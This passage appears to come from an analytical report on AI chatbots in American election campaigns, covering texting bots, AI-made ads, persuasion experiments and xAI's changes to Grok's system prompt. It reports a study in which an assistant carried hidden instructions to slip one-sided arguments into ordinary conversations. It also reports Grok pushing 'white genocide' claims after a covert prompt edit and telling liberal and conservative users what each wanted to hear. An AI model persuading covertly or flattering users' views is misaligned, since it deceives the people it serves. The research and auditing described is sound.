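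Daniels, Anno and Parsi were all long shots, and it makes sense for long shots to adopt chatbots first. They have few volunteers, so a bot adds more to their campaigns, and an embarrassing answer does them less harm because they are already losing. A stronger candidate can benefit from a bot without running it. In Wisconsin, an outside group ran the bot, and a spokesperson for Taylor's campaign said it could not control what such groups did.

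The pattern may also come partly from who talks to journalists. An underdog can get news coverage by being the first to use a bot, while a front-runner doesn't need the coverage. Santalucia told Javaid that clients prefer not to go public, partly to protect their "secret sauce" and partly because nobody knows how voters will react. The known cases may therefore be a skewed sample, like the demagogues whom historians remember.

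In a small survey of 68 campaign professionals, 59% were at least somewhat concerned about a backlash, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*. Only 12%, about eight people, said they always disclosed AI when they used it for something voters would see, and 31% never did or had not decided. Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of the people behind the survey, reports that 78% of 1,010 likely voters in a companion poll said it was at least somewhat important for campaigns to disclose AI content.

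Larger experiments suggest the professionals are right to worry. Across three studies with more than 7,600 Americans, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, found that people generally dislike campaigns' use of AI. Convos says some voters talk longer when they know they are texting a bot, but its co-founder called the evidence anecdotal. People who dislike bots may also never reply. State law in California and North Dakota requires campaigns to identify a virtual assistant in the first message.

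### The case made by rival texting firms

Companies that sell texting by human volunteers have been among the bots' most outspoken critics. Josh Justice, chief executive of the texting platform Peerly, told Javaid that it was unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He said a disclaimer would make it "a lot better" but would defeat the original purpose of such texting, which was to let volunteers talk to voters. He accepts using AI to analyse data and guide volunteers.

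Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of Scale to Win, which works for progressive campaigns, makes a more practical case. A bot may give a voter false information, and a mischievous voter may get it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. A volunteer can also say something awful, but the campaign can blame the volunteer.

Both men would lose business to the bots, so their warnings deserve some suspicion, but Rifkin's argument holds regardless of his motive. Convos limits its bot to the client's own material, which should reduce errors but not eliminate them, because a bot can still misread a question or combine two true statements into a false one. Matt Lusty, a Utah consultant, told KSL that in a 2024 conversation ChatGPT recommended a candidate based on a Trump endorsement that did not exist. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, but the language models behind campaign bots can make the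 same sort of mistake.

Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, has no competing texting product and doubts that bots can make texting effective again. Alter argues that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. AI might still help with turnout, but she would rather use it to find new ways of reaching people. New filters from Apple and other companies may prove her right before voters' responses do, because the filters can move unsolicited texts out of the main inbox.

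### AI-made advertisements and the post-election verdicts

The large sums in the midterms went to advertisements made with the help of AI, not to chatbots. A viewer cannot answer an AI-made video, much as a voter in 1936 could not answer the Voice of Doom. Franz and Ridout (2026) found, in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, that spending averaged nearly half a million dollars per advertisement by early October. The total for the midterms reached $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the advertisements, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

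Deck also reports that the total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle. This implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such advertisements in 2024, which seems too low, probably because few of them were identified that year. Spending did grow, but the multiple is too unreliable to use in a forecast.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for texting bots, but it could be small. If each text cost 3 cents, which is a rough guess, Vector's 2.5 million texts would have cost $75,000. A hundred times that would be only 4% of the spending on AI-made advertisements.

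The advertisements have also received most of the post-election attention. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) appeared after heavy Republican losses. Democrat James Talarico won the Senate race in Texas despite being one of the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes, or realistic AI fakes. These results cannot show that the advertisements failed, for the same reason that Landon's defeat could not show that radio had failed. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements.

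In 2025 the Republican consultant David Kanevsky told NOTUS, a political news site, that campaigns would use AI in the background rather than in advertisements voters saw. The AAPC survey supports the first half of that forecast, but the $187 million in advertising contradicts the second. Forecasts about bots may take longer to judge. The Schneier on Security essay notes that the 2016 Trump campaign relied heavily on digital tools while appearing to neglect them, and suggests that the most important uses of AI in 2026 may not be known until 2027 or later.

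### The four measurements

| Measurement | American campaign bots |
|---|---|
| Audience at first political use | at most about a third of adults used chatbots (December 2023), but nearly all had a phone |
| Adoption lag | about three years so far, and not yet over |
| Rule lag | about two months for AI voices in automated calls (December 2023 to February 2024) |
| Effect on opinion | unknown |

The first row shows a difference from radio, since people needed a radio set to hear Harding's broadcasts, but Ashley could call people who had never opened ChatGPT. The number of chatbot users therefore matters little for campaigns that send their own texts or calls. It matters more for voters who look for political information themselves. In the May poll by caucusai, young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan on asking a chatbot.

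Most campaigns probably do not use chatbots routinely, so the adoption lag has not ended. The two main parties had about 940 nominees for the 470 seats in Congress up for election in 2026. Convos supplied roughly 50 campaigns, which would be about 5% of that total even if all of them had been for those seats, and some were not. Other suppliers had clients too, so the true share could be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to count as routine. The parties took four years to make radio routine, from one presidential election to the next, and chatbots would match that pace if campaigns routinely budgeted for them in 2028.

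Campaigns might not learn the effect on opinion even if they tried to measure it. Suppose Defend Our Courts had texted a random half of its 1.1 million voters and compared turnout between the two halves. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.1 percentage points. A bot that drew replies from 0.9% of the voters it texted and raised turnout among those who replied by 5 points would raise the whole group's turnout by less than 0.05 points.

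## Experiments on how far chatbots change political views

Defend Our Courts could not have measured how its texting bot affected the Wisconsin vote, because too few people replied. Researchers avoid this problem by paying people to talk to chatbots. They randomly assign some participants to a chatbot that argues for a political position and others to a neutral chat, then compare the two groups' opinions. Random assignment isolates the effect of the chatbot better than differences in reception caused by hills and transmitter locations isolated the effect of radio. The weakness of these experiments is that participants might never have started a political conversation with a chatbot on their own.

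### Candidates in three countries

In December 2025 *Nature* published an experiment in which Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point preference scale after about six minutes with the pro-Harris bot. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. When Lin's team repeated the experiment during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, participants moved about 10 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that voters in all three countries shifted towards the candidate they liked less.

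A Trump supporter who goes from 10 to 14 on this scale, where 100 is total support for Harris, will still vote for Trump. A shift of 3.9 points therefore does not mean that 3.9% of Trump voters changed sides. Only people near the middle are likely to change their vote, and by the autumn of 2024 few Americans were near the middle about Trump.

Nature Asia (2025), the publisher's news service, points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Some may have resisted, while others may have gone along because that seemed to be expected, so it is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the measured effect.

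### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The same week, *Science* published a much larger study of policy questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. They could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Averaged over every version of the chatbot, participants' ratings moved 9.4 points further than those of a control group.

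The researchers tested what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. They estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, identical in size but given different training afterwards, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a program that predicted which of a dozen draft replies would be most persuasive and sent that one. It raised a small model that anyone can download and run from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

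These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are probably more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from later in 2025 on 19,145 people and compared them with real campaign advertisements. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points, and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, although the 5.9 comes from an earlier experiment because a fault in the later one replaced the advertisement with a blank page. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, which used older models, had found no difference between chatbots and advertisements.

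The 20 points here and the 9.4 in the British study are in different units. Hackenburg's team measured how far the average person moved along a scale, while Chen's counted how many people ended up as supporters. The second measure often gives a larger number, because a small movement near the midpoint turns a neutral person into a supporter.

### Signatures and donations

People can change their answers in a survey without acting on them, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the voting system. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and an email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share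 who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in March 2026 with newer models and new instructions.

The instructions that changed opinions most won the fewest extra signatures. Bots told to supply facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for bots that could mix facts with emotional appeals, requests for a firm commitment and other techniques. Across all the versions, the effect on opinion was almost unrelated to the effect on signing, but the evidence is limited because one study had only 15 versions and the other had eight, all of which won signatures at fairly similar rates. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The increase in signing among supporters matters to a campaign trying to get its own supporters to vote, though voting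 takes more effort than filling in a form during a paid survey.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slowed-down AI

Chatbots also persuade better than skilled people do, at least in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade were not told whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary survey-takers. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points.

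The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could easily be chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied exactly with the coached debaters.

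In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

### Conversation, tailoring and facts

A chatbot differs from a radio speech in at least three ways that might make it persuasive. It replies to the listener, it can use what it knows about them, and it can produce far more facts in ten minutes than a speaker could. The experiments allow a rough estimate of the effect of each.

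Chatbots are more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. In the study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with the larger GPT-4.5, or about 10 points against 7. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the study by Hackenburg and colleagues is larger and so better able to detect a three-point difference. Part of that difference comes from length, since a nine-minute conversation contains many more words than a 200-word message.

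Tailoring messages to their recipients adds very little. It assumes that different people respond to different arguments. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, note that this assumption is disputed. In the British study, Hackenburg's team gave some bots the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added as much as one point. In an earlier experiment with written messages, tailoring by demographic group added nothing, though Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stress that better models might gain more from it.

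A chatbot adapts to any user, because it replies to the objection the user has just typed. The 0.43 points are the additional effect of giving it a personal file on the user, so a message made for one person may still work better than a message made for everyone. Nobody has yet tested what a chatbot could do with years of a person's private conversations.

Facts seem to matter most for changing opinions, but the evidence is mixed. In the British study, bots told to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for bots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift. In the debating study, the ordinary AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed-down one made about 12.

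The number of words explains only part of the effect. The slowed-down AI wrote less than a fifth as many words as the ordinary version but kept about 70% of its persuasive power, 9.7 points out of nearly 14. The number of claims doesn't explain everything either. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they did just as well as an AI that made 12.

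The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues are the strongest evidence against the idea that more facts always make a chatbot more persuasive. They used the same wording as the British study to instruct bots to use facts, and found no overall gain in persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 became a little more persuasive, but the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the bot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, were much more persuasive, though this may be because bots suggest actions once the user has started to agree. Perhaps newer models supply plenty of facts without being told to, and asking for more only makes their messages duller.

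Claims can persuade people without being true. About 81% of the claims in the British study were mostly accurate, but the most persuasive settings were less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use facts and 78% otherwise. Lying does not seem to cause the persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than before. More likely, a model that has to produce a great many claims runs out of accurate ones. In the debating study, people who heard more false claims were barely more likely to say that their partner had made things up.

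### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

All the experiments so far measure overt persuasion, a conversation openly devoted to arguing for a position. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it slips in arguments along the way. They built a working assistant with web search, voice and a phone version, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to find people to use it. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it, and could bring over their preferences from whatever chatbot they had used before. On 4 August 2026 the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

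- 1,422 people got an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- 1,106 people, the control group, kept the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The assistant had hidden instructions to wait until a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, then add a sentence or two for or against the policy, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it was to leave the policy out. During the eight weeks, the researchers paid all participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

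The stealth group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point, roughly ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot measure. Stealth persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. The 1-point change could be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up.

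The overt conversation had a persuasion rate, the measure used for radio, of at least 21%, not far below Coughlin's 28%. The rate for stealth persuasion was about 2% or a little more. However, Wang measured Coughlin's effect on votes after months of broadcasts, while the chatbot's overt effect comes from a survey that people answered minutes after the conversation.

#### Why so little happened

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and added suggested questions about money to the home page, but 40% of the group had still not encountered the topic by the end. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, although the researchers had picked it because it comes up naturally. About 1.8% of conversations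 were about economic problems and 4.5% about everyday money and work. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, so a company trying to shift opinion on those issues would have had even fewer chances.

But the missed 40% explain only a small part of the gap. About half the stealth group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side. In others it hedged, especially when arguing against basic income, when it often began by listing the benefits. If the whole effect came from the half who heard a clear argument, their views moved by 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of what the overt conversation achieved. On that assumption, missed conversations cut the effect roughly in half, and weaker conversations cut it by a further factor of five.

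The stealth conversations were weaker largely because they were short. The sentences that named the policy came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat, and were an aside in a conversation about something else. The effect probably also faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the topic in the last day before that survey, the effect on those who received the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the average. These people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive. Repeating the argument did not make up for its shortness. Participants whose earlier chats suggested many openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their views changed no more.

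A poor choice of model can't explain the result. In an experiment on paid survey-takers, the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single overt chat. In another test, on the platform itself, paying participants to discuss social media with an assistant told to praise it moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The assistant could persuade people when they discussed the relevant subject with it for long enough.

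Some people noticed the persuasion. The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and pushy than the control group did, and was a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but didn't use it less during the study. The overt conversation came across as more than ten times as pushy as the stealth one. A company that raised its cause more often or argued for it at greater length would probably annoy more of its users.

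The experiment could understate or overstate how much chatbots change political views. Participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which could have put them on guard. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade, which a company could do. But they also paid people to chat, chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views and rearranged the home page to bring it up, so the chatbot had more chances to persuade than it would with real users.

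### How quickly the effects fade

A campaign needs the effect to last until people vote. Several experiments measured participants' views again later, and the table gives the share of the original effect that remained.

| Conversation | Time since | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, in the test by Velez's team | 3 weeks | 58% |
| British policy issues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
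| College fees for immigrants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Social media, same test | 9 weeks | 16%, possibly zero |
| British policy issues, the debating study | 5 to 10 months | about 14% |

In the last row, the effect falls from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders in that study had no detectable effect left. A reasonable working estimate is that about half of a chatbot's effect remains after a month and little remains after a season. A bot that texts voters in early September will have lost much of its influence by November unless it talks to them again, and nobody has yet shown that the effects of repeated overt conversations accumulate.

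### From one conversation to an electorate

By Vector Political's figures, 0.5 to 2% of the people who get a bot's text hold a long conversation. If each of those conversations had the full effect of the overt chat about basic income, the average shift among everyone who got the text would be:

0.005 × 21 = 0.1 points, up to 0.02 × 21 = 0.4 points

If a campaign texts only half the electorate, the average effect across all voters is half as large. Even 0.2 points could decide a very close election, but 21 points is almost certainly too high for a race between a Democrat and a Republican.

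Few Americans have settled views on basic income, which has supporters in both parties, but most voters already know which party they prefer. In the experiments on actual candidates, the shift was 3.9 points in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland. Velez and colleagues also argued against each participant's own view, so almost everyone could shift toward the opposing side, whereas some people who answer a campaign's text already support its candidate.

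People also discount a source that seems to take sides. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they took it to be politically biased. A bot that introduces itself as a candidate's assistant can hardly avoid seeming biased. Such a bot also writes short messages, like the slowed-down AI that lost about 30% of its effect. The 21 points were measured minutes after the chat, before any of the fading in the table above.

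The next table shows how much the answer depends on these choices. The bottom row uses the lower reply rate from Wisconsin, where roughly 0.1% of recipients had a long conversation. The 10 and 3.9 are points on a preference scale, so treating them as votes probably overstates the bot's effect.

| Share who hold a long conversation | 21-point shift | 10-point shift | 3.9-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
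| 2% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

For a partisan race, the right-hand column is the best guide, and its top figure is less than a tenth of a point. In Wisconsin, an effect of 3.9 points would have amounted to 40 to 80 votes out of 1.1 million people texted. Bots may be more useful for persuading supporters to vote, since the petition experiments moved supporters most. If a long conversation raised turnout by as much as it raised signing, about 20 points, the gain would again be 0.1 to 0.4 points. That estimate is also optimistic, because participants signed on the spot, while voters have to act days or weeks later.

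Whether a chatbot is a better buy than a video advertisement depends on how much of each one's measured effect carries over to the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how large a video advertisement's real-world effect would be as a share of its effect in a survey. The median guess was 14%, and the guesses ranged from 1 to 60%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote and an advertisement $100, but they cautiously used the lowest guess, 1%, for the advertisement and assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. With the median guess, the advertisement costs about $7 per vote. Even if chatbots kept their full effect in the real world, they would have to be several times cheaper than they were in 2025 to compete with that.

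Stealth persuasion avoids the cost of finding people to talk to. If one company served the quarter of American adults who use a chatbot every day, argued one side of a ballot measure and got the 1-point shift of the field experiment, the national vote would move by about a quarter of a point. The shift could be smaller because the company would gain nothing from users who already agreed. The 1-point estimate is also uncertain enough that the national shift could be anywhere from zero to nearly a full point.

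## Grok and the power of a model's owner

A company that wants its chatbot to favour a politician or a cause can change what every user reads without buying airtime or sending text messages. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. Grok launched on Musk's social network X on 7 March 2025, according to *Asking Grok* (2026), and users could then bring it into a conversation and get a public reply. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes people asking it to settle their arguments.

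### Baseball and "white genocide"

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that the country's white minority faces organised extermination, in answers to unrelated questions. The South African government says there is no evidence of persecution. Musk, who was born there, had accused the country's leaders of pushing for genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that when a baseball podcast asked Grok about a Baltimore Orioles shortstop's statistics, the reply moved on to white genocide. The same thing happened when someone asked about sinus treatments.

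Because the replies were public, users noticed within hours. When one asked why Grok was obsessed with the topic, it cited instructions from "my creators at xAI", according to SpaceDaily. Chatbots often make up explanations of their own behaviour, but this one was roughly right. Late the next day xAI announced that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had reversed the change, which it said had bypassed its code review. xAI blamed an unnamed employee. *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (Kachwala, 2025) reported that the company also promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

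A changed prompt can do this because a language model writes by predicting how a text continues. Before each reply, the software puts the standing instructions, or system prompt, ahead of the user's post, and the model continues the combined text. If an instruction concerns South Africa, the model may treat South Africa as something the reply should cover, even when the user has asked about baseball. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

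Velez and colleagues told their assistant to wait for a natural opening before it raised basic income. xAI's altered prompt may have had no such condition, or the model may have ignored it. Outsiders cannot check because, as Kröger and Barkett note in *Don't Change My View* (2025), xAI never published that version.

In a similar incident in February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI executive, blamed a former OpenAI employee who he said had not absorbed xAI's culture (The Decoder, 2025). Whether or not Musk knew of either change, one person could alter what every user of Grok on X read, without retraining the model.

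### The prompt changes of July 2025

In July xAI changed Grok's prompt openly. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it described right-wing violence as deadlier than left-wing violence. According to Fortune (2025), xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect, added an instruction against blindly trusting mainstream media on 11 July, and restored the permission on 15 July.

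The *New York Times* measured the effect by putting 41 political questions from NORC to Grok under each of the prompts that xAI had used since May. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*, the 11 July version gave answers further to the right on more than half the questions, mostly about government and the economy. But FlowingData (2025) notes that about a third of the answers moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, so the prompt was a crude way to shift Grok's answers. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, much like ChatGPT's, so the rightward slant came mostly from the prompt.

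Musk sometimes got the specific answer he wanted from Grok. After it named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

An owner's views can also influence a model's answers without an instruction. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts, apparently because the model inferred that it should agree with its owner. The Decoder reported that xAI added a line telling it to rely on independent analysis.

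### How far right is Grok?

Later tests disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which Grok judged controversial claims much as its rivals did. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-played scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven leaned left. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that chance could explain the difference from zero.

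An average can also hide differences in how a chatbot treats users. Timoneda (2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*) had scripted users reveal their politics in conversation and then ask whether abortion should be legal. Two AI models scored the answers from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Grok 3, tested in February 2026, usually declined to take a position, but when it took one it agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 gave strong liberals answers of about 4 to 5 but still agreed with conservatives, averaging 0.8 with the strongest. If refusals count as a neutral 5, Grok 3 averages 5.1 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.7, so the change almost disappears from the average.

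Grok 3 is no longer available to test, so Timoneda could make this comparison only because the February conversations had been saved. The change fits Musk's stated politics, but it could also be an accident of training. Other companies' models change between releases too. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on how evenly they treat matched requests from opposite political sides. Grok's score fell from 67.5% with version 4.1 Fast, the highest in the comparison, to 48.4% with version 4.3. OpenAI's fell from 64.7% with GPT-5 to 43.0% with GPT-5.2.

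Just before the midterms, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts. Of the answers that named a major-party candidate, 97% of GPT's chose the Democrat and 92% of Grok's chose the Republican. Each model refused more than a fifth of the time. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

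OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, and that ChatGPT itself declines to recommend a candidate. The Grok app also declines to. Parikh says simple tricks got both apps to answer, with much the same results (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). Most voters will not use such tricks, so the test is better evidence of the models' leanings than of what the public reads.

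Grok's choices seem to depend heavily on its searches. It often found nonpartisan sites, but a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. When the researchers turned off search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. That test changed two things, but knowing the names should have made choosing easier.

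### Four ways to steer a model

| Method | What the owner controls | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts the model learns from | Very little, unless the owner publishes the data |
| Training feedback | Which draft answers count as good | Published guidelines, but not how raters applied them |
| System prompt | Standing instructions for every conversation | The text, if the owner publishes all of it |
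| Search sources | Which sites the chatbot searches and trusts | The links it cites, but not the pages it passed over |

Training data has the deepest effect and is the slowest to change, because a new mix of texts requires a new round of training. Feedback comes afterwards. In the usual method, as Timoneda describes it, the model generates four to nine answers to each question, people rank them, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If the ranking guidelines favour one side's answers on taxes, the model will carry that preference over to questions no rater saw. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, which may be one reason Grok 3 agreed with both liberals and conservatives. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their guidelines, but companies disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced an answer.

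Of the ways an owner can steer a model, changing the system prompt takes the fewest resources and is the easiest to expose. *The Times* could recreate Grok's earlier versions because xAI had published its prompts after the May episode. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces changes that xAI made to Grok's prompt in a single week, and notes that users normally see neither the changes nor their effects. Published prompts may also be incomplete. Convovo's researchers found additional hidden instructions in some of Grok's queries, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

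Kröger and Barkett tested a way to detect changes to a chatbot's prompt without seeing the prompt. They ask the chatbot the same questions many times on two dates, convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measure how similar the two batches are on average. Then they repeatedly shuffle the answers between the batches. If the shuffled batches almost never differ as much as the real ones, they conclude that something has changed. In 50 trials with Grok 4, the test caught all 37 cases in which they added a conservative Christian slant to the prompt, and it raised no false alarms in the other 13.

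The test is so sensitive that even a typing error in the prompt can trigger it. It cannot show whether a model was slanted from the start. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to the prompt and expect changes to training data or search to be harder to isolate.

Search lets people other than a model's owner influence its answers. Campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. xAI can also publish its own reference works, such as Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by its model. Wikipedia neutrally reports that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). Unlike private chats, the two encyclopaedias are at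 least public, so anyone can compare them.

### One dominant chatbot and many open models

How much an owner could achieve depends on how many people use its chatbot, and most chatbot users use OpenAI's ChatGPT. Pew's figures imply that roughly 43% of all adults use ChatGPT, or nearly nine in ten chatbot users, though many of them also use other chatbots. Evertune, a company that analyses what people ask chatbots, found that 70 to 85% of people asking about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. Google's Gemini came second, so no other chatbot, including Grok, can have had more than 15%. American radio was much less concentrated at its peak, with two big networks and hundreds of independent stations.

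This makes Grok a mild case. A similar change to ChatGPT would reach many times more people, though OpenAI would have far more users to lose if they noticed. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a subtle change would move opinion only slightly. People notice a change as blatant as Grok's in May 2025 within hours.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's permission, are the main counterweight to an owner's power. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026. That is more than good enough for persuasion. The open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion strongly in the overt chats run by Velez and colleagues.

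Campaigns, newspapers and hobbyists can use and retrain open-weight models instead of relying on the big companies, so a model's owner has little power to shut out a campaign. The owner keeps nearly all its power over its own users, because ordinary users mostly open whichever app they already know.

### Company rules for campaigns

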